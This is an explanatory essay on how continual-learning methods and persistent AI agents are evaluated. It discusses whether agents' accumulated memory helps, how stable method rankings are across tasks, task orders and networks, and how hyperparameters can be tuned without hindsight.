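The researchers used several controls to look for other benefits. When they compared equal numbers of candidate solutions, Sonnet 4.6 kept an advantage of 6.5 points, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.4 kept smaller ones, and the other two agents' advantages fell to nearly zero. The pattern was similar when they started timing at the first valid solution. When they also subtracted the quality of that first solution, every agent did worse with its earlier state than without it.

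These controls show that the agents' advantage comes at the start of a project, with no general sign that the agents had become better at improving a solution. This doesn't mean the agents learned nothing. A researcher who starts sooner by reusing last month's code has benefited from experience, and subtracting the head start removes a real benefit. The strictest control also puts a persistent agent at a disadvantage, because an agent that begins with a better solution has less room to improve it.

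Chance also makes the gains hard to interpret. The researchers repeated the comparison only for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across three runs, its gain over the whole period varied by up to 7.14 points, more than its average gain of 6.1. The large gains for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 are probably real, but the other three could be mostly noise.

### Which component caused the gain

A persistent agent keeps its conversation, files and code, and any of these might improve its score. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) raises this as a general objection to subtracting a stateless score from a stateful one. A positive difference shows that the accumulated state was useful, but not necessarily which part of it helped.

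One of the experiments on automated research tested this on a stream of energy-forecasting tasks. Every agent started each project afresh and could receive only written cards summarising earlier experiments. Some agents got cards from the same stream, some got cards from an unrelated stream, and some got none. The unrelated cards work like a placebo because they have the same format but the wrong content.

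Compared with unrelated cards, relevant cards gave three of the four agents a better first solution, by 2.6 to 5.9 points, but made them less efficient over the whole period. With relevant cards, the fourth agent, Sonnet 4.6, had a worse first solution but was more efficient. Unrelated cards improved the final solutions of Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 about as much as relevant ones did, so at least part of the benefit had little to do with what the agents had learned about energy forecasting. The result covers only one stream, and most comparisons rest on a single pair of runs.

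Independent auditors of Epoch AI's board-game benchmark raised the same objection in July 2026. They suggested switching off note-taking, compaction or both to see which accounted for any learning. Epoch AI judged this impractical because agents have to compact their records several times in a single game. It cut the number of practice games instead, but accepts that this does not fully isolate the effect of either mechanism.

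Defenders of whole-system testing reasonably reply that a component's contribution may not be fixed. In an invented example, an agent solves 50% of its tasks with neither notes nor conversation history, 58% with notes alone, 60% with history alone and 61% with both. Notes add 8 points for an agent without history but only 1 point for an agent with it. This is the failure of additivity described earlier, but within a single system. Any division of the total 11-point gain between the two parts depends on an arbitrary rule.

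*SCLATE* (September 2026) tested ten language models with ten combinations of memory system and harness, the program that runs a model and gives it tools. Every memory configuration did better than no memory. But the harnesses had built-in memory, and in 11 of 50 comparisons, adding another memory system made the agent perform worse than it did with the built-in memory alone. Eight of those 11 were in one harness, Hermes, whose built-in notes were already strong. No memory system was best for every model. A research team could therefore test a new memory system against an agent with no memory and truthfully report a success, but a company that added the system to Hermes could still lose accuracy.

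A whole-system score on a company's own stream is therefore the right evidence for choosing between finished products, since the company doesn't need to know why one wins. Researchers who want to build a better system do need to know why. They can run all four combinations of notes and history and report every result. With ten components there would be 1,024 combinations, so they would have to decide in advance which interactions to test.

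## Do method rankings survive a change of tasks or model?

Researchers test a method in one or two set-ups and recommend it for many others. A standard benchmark is enough to support those recommendations if the ranking of methods stays the same when the tasks or the network change. But if rankings often reverse, the winner is a safe choice only for people whose set-up resembles the benchmark's.

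Several recent experiments test whether method rankings stay the same by changing one experimental choice at a time. Scores changed a lot in nearly all of them. The rankings changed less, and some of those changes were due to chance.

### How much of the network to train

Iordache and colleagues varied how much of a network each method could change. They used ResNet-18, a common image network with eight blocks of layers, and trained the last one, two, three or six blocks, or all eight, keeping the others frozen throughout the run. They tested the methods on ten tasks from CIFAR-100 and five tasks from each of four sets of small grey images: MNIST, QMNIST (a reconstruction of MNIST), KMNIST (Japanese characters) and Fashion-MNIST. Every run was task-incremental, and all methods used the same 11 task orders.

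Four of the five methods are the regularisation methods online elastic weight consolidation and Synaptic Intelligence, the distillation method LwF, and Gradient Episodic Memory. The fifth appears as DER, an abbreviation that two methods share. Iordache and colleagues cite Dynamically Expandable Representation, which adds a new part to the network for each task, but they describe a method that replays stored outputs and penalises departures from them. Dark Experience Replay works this way, so they probably ran that one. Their published code would show which method they used. The answer affects which method gets credit for the top scores, but not how well the rankings agree.

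To measure agreement they used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The researchers computed tau between the rankings at different depths, separately for each task order, and then averaged the results. The average ranged from 0.49 on Fashion-MNIST to 0.79 on KMNIST. Five methods form ten pairs, so an average of 0.49 means that about 2.5 pairs change order, and 0.79 means that about one does.

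On CIFAR-100, these were the final average accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Last block | Last 3 blocks | Last 6 blocks | All 8 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER (probably Dark Experience Replay) | 63 | 75 | 79 | 80 |
| LwF | 62 | 75 | 79 | 80 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 57 | 62 | 62 | 63 |
| Online elastic weight consolidation | 52 | 62 | 64 | 65 |
| Gradient Episodic Memory | 52 | 57 | 61 | 71 |

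Gradient Episodic Memory trails Synaptic Intelligence by 5 points when only the last block is trained and leads it by 8 when the whole network is. Chance is very unlikely to explain this reversal, since the standard deviation across task orders was about 2 points at most. But the same two of the five methods rank highest at every training depth, so someone choosing a method would have picked one of them whichever depth the benchmark used.

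Fashion-MNIST has the lowest agreement, but its average scores keep almost the same order across depths. Gradient Episodic Memory and the method labelled DER have the two highest averages at every depth, Synaptic Intelligence comes third or ties for third, and the other two follow. The disagreement arises within single task orders, where scores were erratic. At some depths, a method's standard deviation across orders was 8 points. If the top two methods were truly equal, and so were the other three, chance would swap two of the four tied pairs on average, giving a tau of 0.6 even if depth had no effect.

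Iordache and colleagues attribute the low agreement to a joint effect of depth and task order. They may be partly right, but to show it they would need to repeat runs with the same depth and task order and report how well the resulting rankings agree.

### Why depth could change a ranking

They also offer an explanation, which starts from the quantity a method tries to reduce on task t:

J(θ) = L(θ) + λΩ(θ)

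Here θ stands for the network's parameters, L is the error on the current task, Ω is the method's penalty for losing old knowledge and λ is the weight of that penalty. Each training step moves the parameters against the gradient of J. Freezing some blocks deletes part of that gradient:

new θ = θ − η P∇J(θ)

The projection P sets the entries for frozen parameters to zero, and η is the step size. The rest of the update is the sum of a signal from the current task and a signal from the penalty. The dot product of the two signals is positive when they agree and negative when they compete.

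In an invented network with one early and one late parameter, the task signal is (4, 2) and the penalty signal is (−3, 1). When both parameters are trainable, the dot product of the two signals is 4 × (−3) + 2 × 1 = −10, so learning the new task works against keeping the old ones. When the early parameter is frozen, the dot product is 2 and the conflict disappears. Another method has a different penalty, so freezing the same parameter could create a conflict for it.

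This explains how a ranking could change, but it does not predict which method will gain. Iordache and colleagues prove that a small enough step reduces J by at least (η/2)‖P∇J‖², where ‖P∇J‖² is the squared length of the remaining gradient. That bound holds for every method and concerns the combined objective, not accuracy on old tasks. The equation also fits some methods less well than others, such as Gradient Episodic Memory, which restricts the training step and has no penalty term.

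The main test of the account used LwF on Fashion-MNIST, where both the gradients and the forgetting grew as more blocks became trainable. On CIFAR-100, forgetting did not consistently grow with the number of trainable blocks. LwF's forgetting stayed between 5 and 8 points at every depth. Gradient Episodic Memory's forgetting rose from 15 to 26 points, then fell to 16 when the last two frozen blocks became trainable. Its accuracy jumped by ten points at the same step.

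The researchers did not retune the methods for each depth, so a penalty that suits a fully trainable network may have been too strong or too weak for a single block. They acknowledge this, along with their reliance on one architecture and one scenario. Starting the ResNet-18 from random parameters limits the study's relevance even more, because the frozen blocks never learned anything. Developers usually freeze layers that earlier training has made useful, so the results for the shallow settings may not carry over to a pretrained network.

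### Where to cut the stream

The way a data stream is divided into tasks may be arbitrary. *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning* (Filat, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) cut 40 weeks of traffic records from a Czech internet provider into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days, giving about 31, 9 or 6 tasks. A small transformer used the previous two days of records to predict the average duration of connections at each of 100 internet addresses over the next ten minutes. The stream, model and training budget were the same for every task length.

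The table gives results for the 9-, 30- and 44-day cuts, in that order. Error is the mean squared error multiplied by 1,000. Lower is better for error and forgetting, and higher is better for backward transfer.

| Method | Error | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 12.58 / 10.58 / 30.38 | 0.08 / 0.11 / 5.71 | 0.36 / 0.10 / −5.65 |
| Replay | 13.04 / 10.88 / 30.88 | 0.20 / −0.01 / 2.15 | 1.67 / 0.45 / −1.95 |
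| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.43 / 10.77 / 26.95 | −0.03 / −0.01 / −0.27 | 0.60 / 0.11 / 0.75 |
| LwF | 12.57 / 10.52 / 27.04 | 0.07 / 0.10 / −0.54 | 0.89 / 0.21 / 0.62 |

Changing the task length changes some rankings as well as the scores. Elastic weight consolidation has the highest error with 9-day tasks, ranks third with 30-day tasks and has the lowest error with 44-day tasks. Between 9-day and 44-day tasks, it changes places with all three other methods, so three of the six pairs reverse and tau is zero. The other three methods keep the same order at every task length, with LwF first, then plain training, then replay. On backward transfer, replay falls from first place to third.

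It is hard to tell how reliable these reversals are because Filat and colleagues don't report how much results varied between repeated runs. With 44-day tasks, elastic weight consolidation leads LwF by only 0.09, which could easily be chance. The shift in elastic weight consolidation from 0.85 worse than plain training to 3.43 better is more convincing.

We should treat the large rise in error with 44-day tasks more cautiously than the rankings. The researchers divided each task's target values by the highest value in its training data. A longer task is more likely to contain an extreme peak, so an error of 10 under one cut and an error of 27 under another are on different scales. Each cut also has its own test data. Comparisons between methods under the same cut are safer because the methods share both the scale and the test data.

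### What moving a boundary does

Filat and colleagues also measure how sensitive a cut is to small shifts in its boundaries, without training a network. They compute how much the data differ between neighbouring tasks and between tasks further apart, then move each boundary at random by up to a day and measure how much both sets of differences change. A large average change means the cut is fragile.

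When traffic changes abruptly, moving a task boundary affects short tasks more than long ones. Suppose a traffic measure averages 10 and then jumps to 20 exactly at a task boundary, so the neighbouring tasks differ by 10. If the boundary moves one day later, the earlier task includes a day of the new traffic. A 9-day task becomes a 10-day task with an average of 11, and the difference shrinks to 9. For a 44-day task, the average rises only to about 10.2, and the difference is still about 9.8.

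The traffic data followed this pattern. Mean sensitivity fell from 0.12 for the 9-day cut to 0.08 for the 30-day cut and 0.06 for the 44-day cut. Part of that decline is arithmetic, since one day is 11% of a 9-day task and about 2% of a 44-day one.

However, the fragility measure does not predict how much the scores worsen. The 44-day cut is the least fragile but has by far the largest errors. The 30- and 44-day cuts are the most alike by the researchers' measure of distance between cuts (0.75, against 0.85 for the 9- and 30-day cuts), yet their errors differ far more. A company could use the fragility measure to avoid placing a boundary beside an abrupt change, but it would still have to train the methods to learn which performs best.

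Elena Burceanu of the security company Bitdefender co-wrote both this study and the one on trainable depth. Other groups have tested related choices.

### Changing the order of tasks

Researchers have disagreed about whether task order matters. *A continual learning survey* (2019) found that it had almost no effect on TinyImageNet and on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. In their 2020 survey, Mundt and colleagues reported a large effect when each new task was the one that overlapped least with earlier tasks. *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning* (Bell and Lawrence, 2022) found that reordering tasks significantly changed the amount of forgetting.

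Changing the order of tasks can make them harder to learn for every method without changing which method is best. In *Continual World* (2021), simulated robots learned ten skills in three orders. In the second order, the success rate of elastic weight consolidation fell from 0.66 to 0.46, while that of PackNet, which reserves part of the network for each task, fell from 0.87 to 0.82. These two methods and plain training kept the same ranking in all three orders.

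Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* They trained a network to predict where a road user would be a short time later on four kinds of road: urban merges, highway merges, intersections and roundabouts. They ran all 24 possible orders three times with each of four methods, for a total of 288 runs. One method was plain training, and the other three, Dark Experience Replay, SyReM and GSM, store old examples.

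The first measure was the error on each task immediately after training on it. By this measure, every method came first in at least three of the 24 task orders. Two orders that differed only in their last two tasks produced exactly opposite rankings. In one, GSM had the lowest error (6.1 metres) and plain training the highest (8.3). In the other, plain training had the lowest (5.0) and GSM the highest (8.0).

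The repeated runs show that these opposite rankings came mainly from chance differences in how well networks learned the first task, before the two orders diverged. Both orders began with the urban merge, which had only 5,378 training records, 10 to 25 times fewer than the other tasks. Networks that started there sometimes learned it tolerably and sometimes hardly at all, with first-task errors ranging from 4.7 to 42.9 metres. Without the repeated runs, the result would have looked like strong evidence that rankings depend on order. The winner's lead was larger than the typical variation between runs in only four of the 24 orders.

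The researchers also divided the total variation in this error among its sources. Task order accounted for 71%, the choice of method for 1% and chance between runs for 16%. The remaining 11% was interaction, meaning that the gaps between methods changed from one order to another. Chance alone would have produced about 6% interaction. By the additive test, then, the effects of method and order are not completely separate, but the excess over chance is modest.

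The methods differ much more clearly in their error on all four tasks at the end of training. SyReM averaged 1.08 metres, GSM 1.43, and the other two 1.63. SyReM's lead was larger than the variation between runs in 17 of the 24 task orders, and no other method had a clear lead in any. Li and Lin helped to design both SyReM and GSM, so another team should confirm the size of the advantage. Still, its stability across orders is good evidence that rankings can hold when the task order changes.

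Backward transfer is misleading on the same runs. Networks that began with the urban merge started so badly that they later improved by 12.2 metres on average, but their final error was 1.28 metres, only slightly better than the 1.48 to 1.52 metres for other starting tasks. The first task counts most in the version of the metric used here, because every later test compares the learner with it again. With four tasks, it carries 11/18 of the weight in the baseline. GSM narrowly led on this metric, entirely because of the six task orders that began with the urban merge.

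### Changing the order of classes

When researchers split a dataset such as CIFAR-100 into tasks, the order of the classes also determines which ones share a task. Many papers try three random orders and report the mean. *The Lie of the Average* (Lai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) checked this practice on six CIFAR-100 classes, which can be split into three successive tasks of two in 6!/(2! × 2! × 2!) = 90 ways, few enough to test them all. One prompt method scored between 72.5% and 91.2% depending on the order. The usual three random orders gave a range of 79.7% to 90.7%, which misses the worst cases.

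The proposed remedy, EDGE, tests one easy, one hard and one random class order. It estimates how similar two classes are by using a pretrained language-and-image model to compare their names. A hard order puts similar classes, such as apples and pears, in the same task, and an easy order spreads them across tasks.

Best-case and worst-case rankings can differ. On another six CIFAR-100 classes, the prompt method L2P ranked first of six methods in its best order and fifth in its worst. EASE, which combines small trained modules, ranked last in its best order and third in its worst. Lai and colleagues conclude that a developer worried about a bad stream may need a different method from one hoping for a good stream.

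The average rankings on full-sized datasets were much steadier. The researchers tested six methods with pretrained networks and six without on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-R and CUB, a set of bird photographs. Each group has 15 pairs of methods, which gives 90 comparisons across the three datasets. Replacing the three random orders with the easy, hard and random ones changed which method ranked higher in only two comparisons. Both were near ties between methods with pretrained networks.

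This stability depends on testing every method on the same orders. On the bird photographs, L2P scored between 59.8% and 76.0%, and a related method, CODA-Prompt, scored between 67.8% and 76.4%. CODA-Prompt's lowest and highest scores are both better than L2P's. But a reader who compared L2P's 76.0% from one paper with CODA-Prompt's 67.8% from another would conclude that L2P was 8 points better.

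Such extremes are rare when classes arrive at random. L2P scored below its hard-order result in only six of 600 random orders. They may be more common in practice. EDGE builds its hard orders by grouping similar classes, and a shop that opens one department a month also groups similar products.

### Changing the dataset or the network

A new dataset is a larger change than a new order. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *CLDyB*, ranked seven methods on two standard benchmarks and on tasks from datasets that neither benchmark included. They also built deliberately difficult streams by searching a pool of 26 datasets for tasks and orders that made existing methods do badly. These are final average accuracies in per cent:

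| Method | CIFAR-100 | Difficult streams | Held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiDe-Prompt | 92.6 | 62.5 | 84.9 |
| RanPAC | 92.2 | 56.9 | 81.0 |
| SLCA | 91.5 | 56.2 | 80.3 |
| PGP | 86.9 | 44.0 | 68.7 |
| DualPrompt | 86.5 | 41.9 | 70.8 |
| LAE | 85.6 | 48.1 | 71.1 |
| Plain replay | 67.9 | 54.8 | 79.9 |

Tau is 0.429 between CIFAR-100 and the held-out datasets, and also between ImageNet-R and the held-out datasets, so six of the 21 pairs of methods change order in each case. Between the difficult streams and the held-out datasets, tau is 0.905, and only one pair changes order. Chen and colleagues conclude that their difficult streams predict performance on new tasks better than the standard benchmarks do.

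The rankings may also differ because the scores come from different sources. The paper reports its own runs on the difficult streams and the held-out datasets, all with one pretrained network, but copies the scores for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R from other papers. Plain replay accounts for three of the six reversals between CIFAR-100 and the held-out datasets. It ranks last on CIFAR-100 and fourth on the held-out datasets, and a difference in network, buffer or tuning between the papers could have caused much of that change. The top three methods are the same on CIFAR-100 and the held-out datasets, in the same order.

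Read this way, the study provides some of the best evidence that rankings are stable. Accuracy was about 25 points lower on the difficult streams than on the held-out datasets, and the search had targeted tasks that were hard for HiDe-Prompt, RanPAC and PGP in particular. Even so, the ranking barely changed when one team ran everything with the same network.

A ranking can also persist when it is no longer informative. When Li and colleagues tested methods in LibContinual with a single pass over the data, iCaRL beat LwF and LwF beat elastic weight consolidation on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10 their final accuracies were 42.8%, 26.6% and 10.0%. On ImageNet-R they were 3.0%, 2.4% and 1.5%, and the gap between iCaRL and LwF was smaller than the variation between runs. All three had essentially failed on ImageNet-R, so their order there would not help anyone choose a method.

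There is less evidence on the choice of network, and it comes mostly from teams testing their own methods. *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* tested iCaRL on CIFAR-100 with three networks, and its accuracy ranged from 49.8% to 76.3%. The paper's addition to iCaRL raised accuracy with every network, by 1.0 to 3.4 points. The choice of network therefore affected accuracy far more than the addition did, but the ranking of the two versions stayed the same.

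*CE⁴L* (2026), a benchmark of first-person and third-person video, reports that the relative behaviour of its methods was "largely preserved" when the network changed. *Revitalizing the Beginning* (2026) compares five ways of merging separately trained models. With one large pretrained network, the five methods ranked in the same order on ImageNet-R split into 5, 10 or 20 tasks. But the methods are closely related, and some of their scores differed by only 0.1 or 0.2 points.

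Methods that work in different ways seem more likely to swap ranks. About a quarter of the pairs in LibContinual swapped when it shuffled the classes of five datasets, which also changed which classes were grouped together in each task.

### What this means for the three responses

These results partly support standardisation. When one team tests every method with the same class orders and the same network, large gaps in final accuracy usually survive a moderate change to the stream. A standard benchmark can therefore separate a small group of strong methods from the weak ones. It is much less reliable for choosing within that group, or for predicting results when the composition of the tasks changes as much as it did in the shuffling test. Agreeing on several class orders, including a hard one, would be far easier than agreeing on a single scenario.

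When papers disclose their setup, the details matter more than the categories. The reader who compared L2P with CODA-Prompt needed the order of the classes, because both methods would have had the same marks on the compass for their kind of learning problem. Papers would need to give the dates of the cuts for a continuous stream, and the trainable layers for a partly frozen network. Publishing the score of every run would also help. Li and Lin's team did this, so anyone can check whether a reversal is larger than chance would explain.

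Testing the whole learner as it runs removes one of these choices. Filat and colleagues could have scored every forecast by date, on the same days and in the original units, whatever the length of the tasks. The cuts between tasks would still have affected training, since elastic weight consolidation updates its penalty at each boundary, but they would no longer have affected how the forecasts were scored. But a live stream arrives in only one order, so a company that tests two learners on it finds out only which did better on that stream. It would have to repeat the test in other shops to learn whether the result depended on the order.

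## Can settings be tuned without seeing the future?

Before a shop can compare two learners on its own stream, it has to choose their hyperparameters. These are settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training step), the weight of a penalty that protects old knowledge, and the number of passes over each month's photographs. On a static benchmark, researchers try many values and keep the ones that do best on the validation data. On a stream, this procedure usually relies on data that a deployed learner would not have yet.

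### Why validation data fail on a stream

Suppose the shop camera's developers have a recording of a whole year and set aside a tenth of each month's photographs for validation. They run the camera through the year twice, once at a high learning rate and once at a low one. Suppose the high rate gives 90% accuracy at the end of January and 55% at the end of December, while the low rate gives 85% and 65%. The developers choose the low rate because it gives better accuracy at the end of the year. But if the camera entered service in January and they had only that month's photographs, they would choose the high rate. By the time they could notice the mistake, the camera would have forgotten many of the old products.

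A validation set that covers the whole year reveals which products arrive later and how many updates the camera will go through. The developers' advantage comes from knowing these things, so keeping the validation photographs out of training does not solve this problem.

Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, describe tuning on the whole stream as the dominant practice in the field. They also document that many researchers tuned their methods directly on the test data, which would be wrong on a static benchmark too. The papers they name include those that introduced BiC, WA, PODNet, Dynamically Expandable Representation, FOSTER and EASE.

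Tuning on test data favors settings that scored well by chance. If 30 settings are equally good and their scores vary randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 2 points too high on average. A separate validation set removes this bias, but researchers still choose the settings by running the method on the entire stream before the test.

### A protocol with two phases

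Cha and Cho propose tuning a method on one set of classes and testing it on another. The journal version of 2025 names this the Generalizable Two-phase Evaluation Protocol. It works as follows:

1. Draw 30 random combinations of settings from a fixed list of values for each method.
2. Run each combination through a stream of tasks from the tuning dataset, in five different class orders, and average the results.
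3. Keep the combination with the highest harmonic mean of final accuracy and average incremental accuracy.
4. Train the method from the start on a different dataset with those settings, again in five class orders, and report the average.

Tuning one method on one stream therefore takes 150 runs, and the test takes five more. Both phases have the same number of tasks and classes per task, because Cha and Cho assume that developers can roughly predict these numbers for the real stream and tune on a simulated one that matches.

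For methods that train a network from scratch, they took two non-overlapping sets of 100 classes from ImageNet and made smaller sets of 50 classes from ImageNet and CIFAR-100. They divided each set into either ten equal tasks or six tasks with half the classes in the first. For methods built on a pretrained network, they used the bird photographs of CUB, the renditions of ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong.

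Settings might carry over better to similar data, so Cha and Cho tested two cases. In the high-similarity case, the tuning and test classes came from the same dataset, such as two halves of CIFAR-100. In the low-similarity case, they came from different datasets, such as CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The study included more than 8,000 experiments.

### Methods trained from scratch

The table gives results, in per cent, for ImageNet classes split into ten equal tasks. The first figure in each cell is for the classes used in tuning, and the second is for new classes.

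| Method (year) | Final accuracy | Average incremental accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BiC (2019) | 54.2 / 58.8 | 67.3 / 71.8 |
| WA (2020) | 54.7 / 59.9 | 69.5 / 72.9 |
| PODNet (2020) | 55.4 / 57.5 | 68.7 / 71.8 |
| Dynamically Expandable Representation (2021) | 63.3 / 70.2 | 72.9 / 77.1 |
| FOSTER (2022) | 58.4 / 61.5 | 72.0 / 68.4 |
| MEMO (2022) | 57.9 / 61.9 | 71.3 / 71.4 |

FOSTER, MEMO and a third recent method, BEEF, all expand the network, as Dynamically Expandable Representation does, and their inventors reported small improvements over it. Cha and Cho conclude that on new classes the newer methods are much worse than BiC, WA and PODNet, but this depends on the metric. By average incremental accuracy, FOSTER trails all three, but MEMO is within half a point of BiC and PODNet, a gap far smaller than the variation between class orders. By final accuracy, FOSTER and MEMO beat all three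 older methods.

The appendix gives scores for ten combinations of tuning data, test data and division into tasks. FOSTER's final accuracy was higher than that of BiC, WA and PODNet in all ten. MEMO scored lower than PODNet in four of the five combinations with a large first task, including one where MEMO scored 51.4% and PODNet 64.3%.

The better-supported finding is that Dynamically Expandable Representation held up. It had the highest final accuracy in nine of the ten combinations, and in the tenth FOSTER led it by only 0.6 points. The paper that introduced it is on the list of those that tuned on test data, so a faulty tuning practice does not prove that a method's lead was an illusion. (Its network grows with every task, which is a separate objection.)

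BEEF's main problem was reliability. On several ImageNet streams, its training error stopped being a valid number in some runs, so it has no score there. On one stream where it finished, it reached 75.1% on new classes, close to Dynamically Expandable Representation's 75.8%. On a CIFAR-100 stream, it was 6 points behind.

Cha and Cho interpret the newer methods' results as overfitting to familiar streams. Another possible cause is that 30 random draws were too few for methods with many settings. Cha and Cho's lists of values allow about 25,000 combinations for Dynamically Expandable Representation and about 50 million for FOSTER.

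The scores on the tuning classes support this suspicion. FOSTER's final accuracy was 60.7% with the settings from a public code library and 58.4% with the settings the search selected. Its harmonic mean also fell slightly, from 65.0 to 64.5. MEMO lost about as much. The search therefore did worse than the existing settings for both methods by its own criterion, although it raised BiC's final accuracy from 39.6% to 54.2%.

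FOSTER trailed Dynamically Expandable Representation by 1.3 points with the library's settings, 5.0 points with the selected settings on the same classes, and 8.8 points on new classes. About half of this increase appeared before the methods were tested on new classes. Overfitting to the original stream of classes could explain the other half, although the new classes might also suit one method better.

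### Methods built on a pretrained network

The newest prompt and prototype methods also lost much of their reported advantage. In published comparisons on the bird photographs, each new prompt method had beaten the previous one by 7 to 10 points. When Cha and Cho tuned on half of the bird classes and tested on the other half in 20 tasks, CODA-Prompt scored 58.2% and the older DualPrompt 59.8%. With the same settings on ImageNet-R, L2P, DualPrompt and CODA-Prompt were within 1.3 points of one another.

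EASE had been the leading prototype method. With its original settings on all 200 bird classes, it reached 77.1%, close to RanPAC's 78.3%. With settings tuned on the birds and then used on ImageNet-R, split into ten tasks, EASE reached 62.0% and RanPAC 79.6%. RanPAC had higher final accuracy than EASE in 15 of the 20 tests on new data.

The settings may have left EASE's added modules almost untrained. Its final accuracy on ImageNet-R was almost the same with 10 tasks as with 20, and varied by only 0.06 points between class orders, as would be expected if nearly all of that accuracy came from the frozen network. Cha and Cho do not test this explanation.

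RanPAC's five losses have a different cause. In each, its scores varied enormously between class orders. On one bird dataset, its average final accuracy was 73.7% with a standard deviation of 31.5 points. Most runs probably went well while one collapsed, since four runs at about 89% and one at about 11% would produce those figures. A company that can run its stream only once might prefer EASE's steadier 76.4% to a method that usually scores higher but sometimes fails.

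### Tuning on the first task alone

Cha and Cho show how well settings travel to new classes, but they never tune a method on the test stream itself for comparison, so they cannot say how many points hindsight is worth. Lee, Hellan and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning*, made that comparison. They applied five tuning rules to the same streams:

- Whole-stream tuning runs every combination through all the tasks and keeps the one with the best final validation accuracy.
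- First-task tuning tries every combination on the first task and then fixes the winner for the rest of the stream.
- Current-task tuning chooses new settings for every task, using only that task's validation data.
- Two further rules also retune at every task, but add old data to the validation set, either saved validation images or a sample from the replay buffer.

They tested five replay methods with a buffer of 5,120 images and ten possible learning rates. Two, ESMER and a version of Dark Experience Replay, also had coefficients to tune. The table gives class-incremental accuracy in per cent with whole-stream tuning, first-task tuning and default settings, in that order.

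| Method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 51.0 / 49.6 / 35.4 | 28.0 / 28.5 / 16.3 |
| iCaRL | 54.3 / 52.6 / 11.5 | 37.1 / 36.4 / 5.3 |
| ER-ACE | 55.6 / 56.4 / 42.7 | 38.9 / 36.9 / 25.8 |
| ESMER | 56.2 / 56.6 / 42.9 | 47.3 / 46.7 / 33.1 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 56.0 / 55.2 / 46.1 | 39.9 / 36.0 / 25.7 |

The choice of settings matters, since the defaults did much worse, but knowing the future helped little. In the task-incremental scenario, settings tuned on the first task scored an average of 0.84 points lower than settings tuned with knowledge of later tasks. In the class-incremental scenario, Lee and colleagues report a gap of 0.42 points, but their published scores give an average gap of 0.65.

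First-task tuning also takes much less computation. Dark Experience Replay had 90 combinations of settings to try. With ten tasks, whole-stream tuning takes about 900 single-task training runs, compared with about 100 for first-task tuning.

Lee and colleagues suspected that first-task tuning worked because all the tasks were equally large and about equally hard. To test this, they built streams of 20 uneven tasks, with two to nine classes each. The average loss was still only 0.39 points.

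Small average losses can hide changes in ranking. When first-task tuning replaced whole-stream tuning, Dark Experience Replay lost 3.9 points on Tiny ImageNet and dropped from second place to fourth. Across the five class-incremental streams, 8 of the 50 pairs of methods changed order. Most of those pairs were close, and with only three runs of each method, some of the changes are probably due to chance. Either tuning rule could produce a good learner, but researchers who claim a 2-point lead need to say which rule they used.

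The retuning rules did no better overall, and the one that used the buffer sometimes did far worse. On the uneven Tiny ImageNet stream, Dark Experience Replay scored 25.8% with that rule, compared with 46.4% with whole-stream tuning. The network had already trained on the images in the buffer, so its accuracy on them was a poor measure of how much it had forgotten.

### Why the two studies can both be right

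Lee and colleagues compared tuning rules on the same stream. Their first task came from the same dataset as the later ones, so it was about as good a preview as a developer could hope for. Cha and Cho used the same tuning rule but changed the data, in some cases from birds to drawings and sculptures. Settings can therefore work nearly as well on one stream as those chosen with hindsight, yet work badly on another.

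The studies also differ in how many settings they tuned. Lee and colleagues searched over at most three for each method, whereas Cha and Cho searched over 13 for FOSTER. A learning rate that suits the first ten classes of CIFAR-100 is likely to suit the next ten, but there is less reason to expect a combination of 13 values, chosen as the best of 30 random draws, to suit them as well.

First-task tuning also cannot show how strong to make the penalty in elastic weight consolidation, because there is nothing to forget during the first task and the penalty has no effect until the second. Lee and colleagues did not encounter this limit because all five of their methods use replay. Tuning on the first pair of digits could not have led van de Ven and Tolias to the much stronger penalties that worked for them.

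Tuning on the first few tasks avoids this difficulty, because some forgetting can occur during the search. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* proposed this rule for learners that see each example once. *Online Continual Graph Learning* (Donghi, Pasa and colleagues, 2025) followed it for networks that classify the nodes of a growing graph, such as papers in a citation network. It tuned on about the first 20% of the tasks, or on two tasks where the stream had only five. Such a search could still miss a failure that begins later, for example at the thirtieth task.

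### Tuning over a lifetime in reinforcement learning

The same argument about slow failures arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024) object that researchers normally tune an agent over its whole lifetime, even when they present it as a continual learner. In Atari games, for example, researchers test each setting for 200 million frames and then report results over 200 million frames. The operator of a water treatment plant could not run it for years with each candidate setting before choosing one.

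Mesbahi and colleagues propose limiting tuning to the first k per cent of an agent's lifetime. If an experiment lasts 10 million steps and k is 1, researchers run every setting for 100,000 steps, choose the best, and then run a new agent with it for the full 10 million. They propose this as a test that favours agents that depend less on their settings, not as a good way to find settings.

They first applied it to DQN, a standard agent that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each possible action and has more than 14 settings. In one game, the agent moved a paddle to catch falling objects, and every 10,000 steps the experimenters swapped two entries in its observations. The tuning period included ten of these swaps, so the agent had experienced some change before its settings were fixed. With 1% tuning, its performance still collapsed after the first 100,000 steps. Mesbahi and colleagues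 tried three ways of picking the best setting, including one based on the worst run, and none prevented the collapse.

DQN also collapsed when balancing a pole on a cart, a task whose rules never changed. Its settings worked for 100,000 steps but could not sustain learning for 10 million. Early data can therefore mislead even when the task stays the same, and a developer cannot fix this by finding a more representative sample of the same length.

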